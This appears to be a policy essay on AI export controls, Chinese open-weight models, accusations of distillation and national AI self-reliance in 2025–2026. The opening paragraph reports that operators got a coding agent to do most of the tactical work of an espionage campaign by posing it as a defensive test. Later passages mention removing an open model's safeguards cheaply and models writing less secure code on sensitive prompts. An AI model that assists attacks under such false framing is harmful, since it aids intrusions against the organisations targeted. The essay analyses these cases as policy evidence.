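There is good reason to keep such models from some people. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the group's operators got Anthropic's coding agent to do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work by presenting it as a test of defences. The operators used ordinary commercial accounts. Without access, such a group would need more skilled people or a weaker model. But restricting access by nationality is a poor way to stop it, because a spy could borrow an American account, and the rule would also exclude honest foreigners such as Canadians.

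Restricting access also gives defenders time. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in British tests, and its weights became public almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Glasswing's members therefore had at most that long to fix flaws before anyone could download a tool of this quality. Those months were valuable because so few of the flaws were patched in April.

For two weeks after the June directive, no customer could use Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had made for defenders, and then only American organisations got it back. The European Union had negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days, according to Chatham House. Banks and power companies in allied countries often run the same software as American ones, so a flaw that a European team finds and reports protects Americans too. Foreign safety institutes also lost the chance to examine the models, although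 the British one had helped test Fable 5 before its release.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of what Commerce did. If officials believed that foreigners could use the bypass to get dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and judge the technical merits afterwards. A government can restore access to a model, but it can't take back an attack tool that a foreign agency has already obtained. This argument is strong for a pause of a few days but weaker for one of 18 days, because anyone who wanted the same help could have asked a different model on the first evening.

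Commerce published no criteria for imposing or lifting the restriction, so companies and allies also could not predict what would happen next. Anthropic argued that if a single narrow bypass justified a recall, nearly all new releases would have to stop, because no developer knows how to make safeguards perfect. Yet days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against arbitrary decisions. No comprehensive federal AI law existed to provide that power, as the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out, so officials used a law that Congress had written for other purposes.

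Both restrictions kept a hacking model away from most of the world. In April, Anthropic selected users based on what they would do with the model, while the June order restricted access by citizenship. Only Anthropic's approach matches the aim of helping defenders. In October, Anthropic extended it with a programme in which security professionals apply for one of three levels of access, depending on their work.

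### How far the encryption comparison holds

Critics of the directive often argue that governments cannot keep software within their borders, and they usually cite encryption. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in the 1990s American law put strong encryption in the same category as weapons and limited its sale abroad. Academics published the methods, programmers shared the code and American companies pressed for change. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser similarly argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI models from spreading.

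The comparison with encryption software fits open-weight models well but hosted models poorly. In the 1990s, officials could not delete an encryption program from a computer abroad. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers in an evening because they had never held a copy. A frontier model is also harder to replace than encryption software, which a good programmer could write on an ordinary computer using a published method. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a frontier training programme in 2026.

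The capability does spread, so a control on a hosted model works only until somebody else offers something as good. For hacking, that has recently taken between four and seven months. For the tasks in Amazon's report there was no delay, if Anthropic's tests are right, because Kimi K2.7 could already do them. To judge whether such a control is worth imposing, officials need to ask what the model can do that no other available model can. In June they seem to have asked only whether the safeguards had failed.

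Woodward and Rogoyski offer satellite navigation as a second parallel, which fits a hosted model better than encryption does. The United States had control over GPS that it lacked over encryption. It deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. After the June directive, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight, and some allies began to consider alternatives more seriously.

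The ability to withdraw a model is also useful in diplomacy. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that Washington could offer China tightly controlled access to Mythos in exchange for restraint. A state that hands over chips or weights has to trust the recipient afterwards, but it can supply a hosted model month by month and stop if the other side breaks the agreement. That would ease the commitment problem for the United States, but China would have to worry that Washington might cut it off anyway, as it had just done to its own allies. The offer would also lose value each time a Chinese model caught up, as K3.1 Pro did with Mythos 5.

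## Open-weight releases and the dispute over distillation

On 27 July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, after which it could no longer withdraw the model the way Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 in an evening. By then President Trump had threatened to block Americans' access to Chinese models, and White House officials had accused Moonshot of building K3 by copying an American model.

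### Why give a strong model away

Moonshot released K3's weights for free despite the expense of training the model, probably in large part because it was short of chips. Kyle Chan, who studies China's technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that publishing the weights lets a company draw on computing capacity that others have built. A cloud company that hosts K3 can answer requests that Moonshot's own servers could not, and Moonshot can still sell subscriptions to customers who prefer to deal with it directly. CSIS had expected limits on chips to keep Chinese firms from serving customers worldwide, but open release weakens those limits because an American or European data centre can run a Chinese model on chips it bought legally.

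Outside developers also find faults in a published model, adapt it and make it run faster at their own expense. In GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed*, the law professor Chinmayi Sharma points out that this is particularly useful to a company trying to catch up with or displace a market leader.

Free weights also put pressure on rivals' prices. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) estimates that Chinese models offer about 90 percent of the capability of American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have to recover the cost of their data centres through fees, which is harder when customers can get most of the same work done elsewhere. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" in a post that Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discusses. His employer has an obvious interest in the matter, but if he is right, open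 release suits a country that is behind, because it reduces the revenue that helps the leader pay for its next training run.

A widely used model can also set informal standards. Programmers write tools and tests for the models they know, which makes those models the easy choice for the next project. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", according to a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. The committees also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the approach as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

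Beijing's public position is more guarded. When Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference on 17 July, he said that countries must "encourage open source and openness". But Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that this was in the first of Xi's four points, and the second was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Five days later, Li (2026) reported in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2* that Beijing was weighing its own controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Some new Chinese licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chip shortage gives Chinese companies a reason to keep publishing model weights, but if China took the lead, its government would have less reason to let rivals download them.

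### Why nobody can recall a release

Sharma notes that because nobody can recall published weights, users can keep running an old version even after the developer discovers a serious flaw. They can also strip out the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), an account of the House report, says that doing this to the newest model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) cost an estimated $4,400 and cut the model's refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

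A government ban on a published model therefore stops only the people who obey it. In a statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei argued that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so under a ban on Chinese models they would keep their copies while law-abiding companies deleted theirs. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts dealings with named foreign organisations, but anyone can still download its model.

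Governments have more power before a release than after it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, since a developer needs them before it has any weights to publish. A developer also keeps some power over people who have already downloaded its model, because their copy doesn't improve. Within months they need a newer version to stay near the frontier, and the developer can decide not to publish it.

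American open models would create the same problem for Washington. If an American company releases an open model good enough to replace K3, Chinese developers and the Chinese army can download it too. The US government therefore can't fully pursue both its aim of beating China in open models and its aim of keeping China from acquiring American capabilities.

### From a threatened ban to narrower rules

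The day after K3's launch, David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, used the launch to argue against regulation. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes him as saying that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and proposals for federal approval of new models. Axios suggested he was responding to Anthropic's June proposal to let the government block unsafe models.

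K3 was weak evidence for Sacks's view. Washington first restricted an American model only five weeks before K3, and a model of that size takes months to develop, so American rules can hardly explain how Moonshot caught up. His argument is stronger as a warning about the future, because a long review process would delay American models but not Chinese ones.

Others in the government wanted to act against Chinese developers directly. By 23 July Trump had threatened to block access to Chinese models, and Scott Bessent had warned of sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). In 2025 the Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), and officials were now also discussing procurement limits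 and security warnings. Beijing called the threats "technological bullying". Chinese experts quoted in Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026) predicted that restrictions would expose weaknesses in American AI without stopping China's progress.

The threat divided the American industry. On 24 July more than 20 companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging the government not to restrict open-weight models. Meta, Google and OpenAI also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Microsoft and Nvidia benefit from open models, which increase demand for cloud services and chips. OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed but publish weaker ones.

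Anthropic was the only major American developer that did not sign. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so the company gave up less by opposing a ban than it might seem.

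No general ban followed. As of mid-October, the government had not put Chinese developers on the Entity List over distillation (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Congress was working on limits to what federal agencies could buy, and in September it had advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security took the firmest step by barring DeepSeek from the systems of all federal civilian agencies (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

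| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Three federal agencies publish an advisory on Chinese distillation | American AI companies, as advice |
| 1 October | Two members of the House introduce the China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and their software suppliers, if it becomes law |
| By mid-October | The Senate's draft defence bill includes a ban on models from at least ten Chinese companies | The Department of Defense, if it becomes law |
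| By 19 October | The Department of Homeland Security bars DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department restricts chips for overseas data centres with large Chinese customers | Chinese developers that rent compute |

Government purchasing rules can also affect private companies. The FIREWALL Act covers software built on a restricted model, so a company using such a model might have to choose between it and its federal customers. In November, the coding platform Cursor was considering dropping Chinese models because of the geopolitical risk, while the Indian company Sarvam was starting to sell them, according to *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026).

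It isn't clear why Trump did not carry out his threat. The industry's letter, the difficulty of enforcing a ban and the September summit with Xi may all have contributed. A ban might also have cost Chinese developers little, because some of the largest American users of their models paid them nothing.

### What the House investigation found

The evidence about those users comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, the two House committees' joint report, published on 20 November 2026. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, began the investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, and added the delivery company DoorDash in July. Their staff examined documents, written answers and internal test records from the three companies. The committees also heard classified briefings and held closed meetings with federal agencies,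 industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), they also looked at whether American companies had a good alternative to expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The public learned that Anysphere's Composer 2 contained a Moonshot model only when an independent developer recognised it.

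The chairmen compared this with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap equipment spread through American phone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because many uses of a model may be easier to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. However, a Chinese model may be harder to find than a Huawei radio. A company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product, and there may be no payment to China to reveal its origin.

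The committees had only rough figures for the wider economy. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading online collection of open models. Downloads measure interest better than use, since a download for a student's experiment counts as much as one for Airbnb's help desk. In the latest independent ranking the committees examined, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

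The committees also found a July tender for a Chinese army cyber training centre that required DeepSeek, and a separate military project that called for models from four Chinese developers. These documents show that the Chinese army wants models that American companies also use, but not that it gains anything when Airbnb runs one in an American data centre.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) outlines the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want an American programme to develop open-weight models, systematic testing of Chinese ones, and an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product. They would keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. None of these limits would stop Airbnb from using Qwen in its help desk. Mark Montgomery,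 of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost". If he is right, a bill of materials won't change much by itself, because buyers will still choose the cheaper model.

### The accusations about distillation

Distillation saves compute because a "student" model trained on the useful answers of a stronger "teacher" needs less trial and error to learn to solve hard problems. Developers often do this with their own models, as DeepSeek did with V3. The practice is legal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to train competing systems, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne.

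In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused mostly China-based groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba's Qwen team had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through about 25,000 fraudulent accounts in 44 days. That averages 26 exchanges a day per account, about what a busy office worker might have, so no single account would have stood out by volume.

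The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI went further on 8 September, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. CyberScoop quoted their claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

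The accusation about K3 is more specific. White House officials said Moonshot had used distillation to steal the capabilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). Moonshot denied it, and GZERO Media reports that several AI researchers questioned whether it was technically plausible. If the officials meant Fable 5, the timing makes the accusation less plausible. The public had access to that model for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3's launch, which is long enough to collect many answers but leaves very little time to train a huge model on them. Moonshot could have learnt from older Claude models over a longer period, but that would be a different accusation.

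American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. The two governments therefore still had to agree on which kinds of distillation count as theft.

### How much distillation explains

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described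 using OpenAI's models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encouraged distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contained no instruction to distil American models.

These records are good evidence that distillation from American models is common in China and that many researchers see no reason to hide it. They are much weaker evidence about the best Chinese models, because the examples concern particular skills and smaller systems, and one team that published in February 2026 was still using GPT-4o, released in 2024.

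A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters gives no figures from either side. The amount of distilled text is also a poor measure of its effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so ten billion tokens of answers from American models would make up less than 0.1 percent of a training set that size. But developers can use distilled answers late in training, when a small amount of good material has a large effect.

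Chan thinks the gap between K3 and the best American models is too narrow for distillation alone to explain. Amodei, however, expects distillation to produce a narrow gap, because he believes it can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. A Chinese model that clearly surpassed its supposed teachers would be better evidence for Chan's view. K3 did beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding, but that is one skill, and further training can take a student model past its teacher in a narrow field.

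Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center credits much of K3's success to talent and resources, but she compares distillation to teaching pupils to pass tests. If she is right, distillation could make Chinese models look better on familiar benchmarks than on new ones. Open models show longer lags on private benchmarks, which would fit her explanation, but tuning models to published questions could produce the same pattern.

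The best evidence may come from making distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic limited how much of its models' reasoning users could extract, improved its detection of bulk collection and raised the cost for suspected distillers. By the company's account, which Zhou summarises, these measures cut the reasoning that outsiders could extract by 90 to 99 percent, and Anthropic banned tens of thousands of accounts. It also lost revenue and risked disrupting honest customers. Anthropic urged other American companies to adopt similar defences, because distillers would otherwise move to the least protected service. Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for the government to intervene in open models.

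American safeguards helped delay Z.ai's next flagship, which suggests that distillation matters to at least one leading Chinese developer. A wider slowdown among Chinese developers in 2027 would be further evidence that it matters, though the limits on rented chips could also cause one. Chinese developers can also buy training material openly. The House committees cite a *Forbes* report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year from selling it to them.

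### Arguments for and against openness

The companies that signed the July letter warned that restrictions would leave critical technology "in the hands of a few providers". Anthropic's customers had experienced the risk of such dependence in June, when they lost access to Fable 5 overnight. Critics reply that cheap Chinese models may reduce competition in the long run. The House committees found that state investment and subsidised computing were helping leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses, and Montgomery believes the aim is to drive competitors out of the market. If that happened, prices could rise, but customers would have some protection because they could keep using the versions they had already downloaded.

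Supporters also value open weights because outsiders can check a published model independently, without its developer's permission. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Scientific American that the weights still leave a lot hidden, because a developer can publish them without revealing its training data or methods. Not every test needs the weights. The British and American institutes published their assessment of K3's hacking ability four days before Moonshot released the weights. The weights matter more for closer examination, such as finding out how cheaply someone can remove the safeguards.

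Hidden behaviour is a more serious worry for a company that builds its products on a model. Independent researchers cited by the House committees found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. The committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, but this does not make the code it writes any safer. But a closed model could have similar faults, and its users would have fewer ways to look for them.

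Xi presents openness as a matter of fairness to poorer countries and has spoken of preventing "new historical injustice in AI". A state that holds a copy of the weights doesn't have to worry that a foreign government will switch the model off, but it still needs hardware. Even at half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, about ten times the memory of an H200 chip. A ministry or a large university could afford to run it, but many smaller users would have to rent access from a cloud company, which could cut them off.

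The most serious objection is misuse. In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attack used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Closed models have also helped attackers, as Anthropic found in 2025, but a closed developer can at least ban the attackers' accounts. In their letter, the companies argued that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei doubts this, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly while a defence would take years. Software defenders are in a better position because they can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it.

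Amodei therefore wants safety tests to determine which models are too dangerous to publish. These tests would have to cover Chinese developers too, because American rules cannot stop them from releasing models. He thinks limited cooperation may be possible on biological weapons, since preventing them is in China's interest too.

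## Investment and the search for self-reliance

R1 convinced many investors that AI would need fewer chips, but the companies that buy the most chips never acted on that idea. R1 also encouraged several governments to think they could afford a model of their own. The evidence for this was weaker than ministers hoped, but the loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave dependent states a stronger reason to want some control over the AI they use.

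### How cheaper AI can raise spending

A sudden drop in the cost of AI lowers demand for chips because each task needs less compute, but it also raises demand because people run more tasks when they are cheaper. The economist William Stanley Jevons noticed this pattern in the 1860s, when steam engines were becoming more efficient and Britain was burning more coal.

The result depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tasks a month at $1 each, and a better method cuts the price to 10 cents. If the company now runs 4,000 tasks, its monthly bill falls from $1,000 to $400. If it runs 10,000, the bill stays the same, and if it runs 20,000, the bill doubles to $2,000.

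More generally, let the compute needed for a task fall by a factor k, let the price fall in proportion, and let the elasticity be ε at every price. The number of tasks then rises by a factor of k^ε, and total compute changes by a factor of

k^(ε − 1)

Total compute therefore grows only if ε is above 1. For a tenfold saving (k = 10), the formula gives these results:

| Elasticity | Number of tasks | Total compute |
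|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 0.32 times as much |
| 0.9 | 7.9 times as many | 0.79 times as much |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as many | 1.26 times as much |
| 1.2 | 15.8 times as many | 1.58 times as much |

Estimates of the elasticity fall on both sides of 1. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (Hull and Sattath, 2026) collects several for rented cloud computers. One study put it at 1.2 in 2013, but more recent ones mostly give figures between 0.5 and 0.94.

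Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, measured demand for AI models using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies often host the same open model at different prices. When a host cut its price by one percent, its traffic rose by about 1.1 percent. Some of the added traffic came from other hosts, so demand across the whole market must respond less to price. Demirer and colleagues concluded that cheaper AI was unlikely to raise total spending in the short run.

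That would have supported the investors who sold Nvidia, but the same data also give a reason to doubt it. The price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, while the average price customers paid per token stayed roughly constant. Many customers evidently used the savings to move to better models. An elasticity measured from daily price changes misses this shift, as well as uses that nobody has thought of yet.

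It also leaves out training. A developer with better methods can build a better model on the same budget, and one that sees its lead shrinking may decide to spend more.

### Two market shocks and a spending boom

Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent on 27 January 2025, cutting its market value by $589 billion. According to The Edge Singapore, this was the largest one-day loss in US stock market history, more than twice the previous record. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reported that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each lost over 10 percent.

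Less than two weeks later, the four largest American buyers of computing equipment forecast that they would spend 30 percent more in 2025 than in 2024, according to The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025). The bank UBS had a lower estimate, but raised it after R1 and saw little near-term threat to spending from cheap models. The companies went on to spend even more than they had forecast, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) and Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026).

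| Year | Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $151 billion |
| 2024 | $246 billion |
| 2025, as forecast in February 2025 | More than $320 billion |
| 2025, actual | $359 billion |
| 2026, as forecast in February 2026 | About $650 billion |
| 2026, as forecast in October 2026 | $720–740 billion |

Markets reacted less to Kimi K3. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reported that Nvidia was down 1.2 percent on the afternoon after the launch. Even that drop is hard to attribute to K3. Chip shares were already falling, and *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing* (Choe, 2026) also described the effects of the war with Iran. By late July, South Korea's stock index, which depends heavily on makers of memory chips, had lost 34 percent in 25 trading days, according to *Investors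 cool on red-hot chip stocks* (Axios, 2026). That slide began in June, before anyone outside Moonshot had used K3.

Shares in some companies fell much further than Nvidia's that day. The chip manufacturer TSMC lost 7 percent, and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, lost 9 percent. Z.ai, a Chinese developer that competes with Moonshot, lost almost 30 percent. Z.ai sells models, so its investors were probably worried about a stronger competitor, not demand for chips.

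Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) argued that K3's launch was good news for Nvidia, because anyone who wants to run the full model needs a cluster of GPUs costing several million dollars. Other analysts thought K3 cast doubt on American companies' heavy spending. The companies barely changed their spending plans between July and October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because of late deliveries, and Meta raised the bottom of its forecast range by the same amount.

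This is good evidence against the prediction that cheap Chinese models would make American companies stop buying chips. It is weaker evidence for the Jevons paradox, because models also became much more capable over these two years, and companies may have been spending to keep up with each other rather than to meet demand.

They may also be spending too much. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. Yet Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast that nine American and Chinese cloud companies will spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, up from $957 billion in 2026. The next cost shock could therefore reach companies with much less cash to spare than they had in January 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski add that a loss of confidence in the heavily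 indebted AI developers could interrupt other countries' access to models without any government ordering it.

### Public money before and after R1

Washington responded to DeepSeek's R1 mainly by making it easier for companies to build. On the day Nvidia's shares fell, Trump called R1's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. Six days earlier, he had stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. The money was private, and the companies had been working on the plan before R1 came out. Congress approved billions of dollars for military AI in July 2025, but the military had wanted AI long before DeepSeek existed.

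China's government had been paying for self-reliance for years, mostly because of American chip controls. In May 2024 it set up its third state fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). R1 helped Beijing argue that this approach was working, and in March 2025 the government announced a state-backed venture fund for AI and other new technologies. The fund aimed to attract about a trillion yuan over 20 years, much of it from local governments and private investors, so the total is a poor measure of the central government's contribution.

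The chip programmes appear to be producing results. Gordon reports that Meituan, a Chinese food-delivery company, trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, and that DeepSeek's V4 can run on Huawei chips. Chips take years to develop, so these results owe more to the long-running programmes than to anything Beijing announced after R1.

Dates help to separate new programmes from plans that governments later presented as a response:

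| Programme | When announced | What was new after R1 |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, about 104 billion rupees | March 2024 | A call for an Indian foundation model, within the existing budget |
| Canada's C$2 billion for domestic compute | April 2024 | Nothing, as the money came first |
| China's third chip fund, 344 billion yuan | May 2024 | Nothing, as the money came first |
| Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan | 13 January 2025 | Nothing, as the plan came a week earlier |
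| Stargate, up to $500 billion | 21 January 2025 | Little, as the companies had planned it earlier |
| The EU's InvestAI, with a target of €200 billion | 11 February 2025 | A fund for very large data centres, with the first public money from existing programmes |
| China's state venture fund, about 1 trillion yuan | March 2025 | A new fund, but AI is only one of its purposes |

A cost shock can redirect public money without adding much to it, as happened in India. On 30 January 2025, ten days after DeepSeek released R1, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, invited proposals for an Indian foundation model. He pointed out that DeepSeek had used about 2,000 chips, far fewer than the government was about to make available to Indian developers.

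That comparison repeated a common mistake about the $5.6 million. About 2,000 chips were enough for V3's final training run, but DeepSeek and its parent may have owned 60,000, and they had years of experience using them. In April 2025 the Indian government picked Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build the model. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the result as a model for Indian languages, with uses in health and education, and they judge India's programme by its usefulness rather than by how close it comes to the frontier.

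### After the loss of Anthropic's models

The June 2026 directive led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. It surprised dependent states by showing that they could lose access to AI within hours, not by changing what they knew about its cost.

Europe's politicians were worried about AI sovereignty before the directive. At the start of the year, Adam Segal noted in the collection by McGuire and colleagues that many Europeans were already talking about it. InvestAI, which is meant to pay for four or five "gigafactories" (data centres with about 100,000 AI chips each), was more than a year old when the directive came. The directive made the case for sovereignty more urgent, but a gigafactory would not have helped in June, because Europe had no model of its own that could do what Mythos 5 did.

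Britain was in a similar position. It had committed £2 billion to increasing public compute twentyfold by 2030, and in April 2026 its Sovereign AI Unit began investing £500 million in domestic companies. A consortium of British firms was already building an open-weight national model. In June the government published a £1.1 billion hardware plan, including £750 million for a supercomputer due in 2030. A plan of that size takes months to prepare, so the directive probably had little influence on it. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining exposure for a country as well equipped as Britain is mainly diplomatic, because British hardware cannot guarantee access to an American model.

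Canada's main investment in compute also came before the directive, and a new data centre there would have had the same limits.

Diplomacy was a quicker option for allied governments. The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies including the United States, discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected countries access to the most advanced models. Chatham House describes the talks as an attempt to renegotiate such a scheme, and warns that favouring some countries would make others fear a growing gap in capability and security. By the start of July, Anthropic was working with the US government to let some foreign organisations use Mythos 5 again.

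Such a scheme would help Britain, Canada and France much more than India or Kenya. It would also give Washington bargaining power. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a partnership that includes a huge AI campus, and Washington might ask other countries for similar concessions. Countries would also have to rely on the American government to keep its promise of access, as nothing the European Union had obtained from Anthropic could bind the Commerce Department.

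### A strategy with several layers

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that dependent states should stop trying to own frontier AI and prepare to cope without it. Their proposal combines measures that fail in different ways. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Layer | What a state would do | Cost | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | Mostly diplomatic effort | The supplier breaks its promise |
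| Control over running models | Use domestic data centres for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The state still imports its chips |
| Open-weight backups | Store the weights at home and regularly practise switching to them | Part of the data-centre budget | Developers stop publishing new versions |
| Pooled capacity | Share supercomputers with neighbouring or allied states | Divided among members | Members disagree about who may use them |
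| Talent | Train people to test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Trained people move abroad |
| Basic security | Patch software, protect passwords and monitor networks | Varies | Attackers find flaws that nobody has patched |

They recommend that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model as a backup. They also insist on storing the weights, because a state that uses an open model through somebody else's cloud service can lose access to it as easily as to a closed one.

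Storing the weights is cheap, but running the model is expensive. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run K3. One installation would serve only a limited number of users, so a country that wanted to move its hospitals, banks and ministries to the backup on the same day would need many more. W&R's estimate of up to a few hundred million dollars is therefore plausible for essential services but not for a whole economy.

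In June 2026, the backup would also have worked better for some tasks than for others. A country does not need a frontier model to sort security alerts, review code or decide which flaws to patch first, but it may need one to find unknown flaws before an attacker does. Open models were then several months behind in hacking. K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 in British tests, so a similar shutdown in December would do less harm to a country that had prepared for it.

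Most of the equipment in such a backup would still come from American companies, but chips already installed would keep working if those companies stopped selling more. A state that runs its own copy of a model therefore has years to adjust to a chip embargo, whereas Anthropic's customers had only one evening to adjust. If China stopped publishing its best models, or Washington pressed its allies not to use them, the stored copy would still work, though it would slowly become outdated.

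Basic security is the least glamorous layer of investment but probably the best value. The attacks Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed mostly exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. They think a pound spent on securing critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training a model.

### Why so few states can train at the frontier

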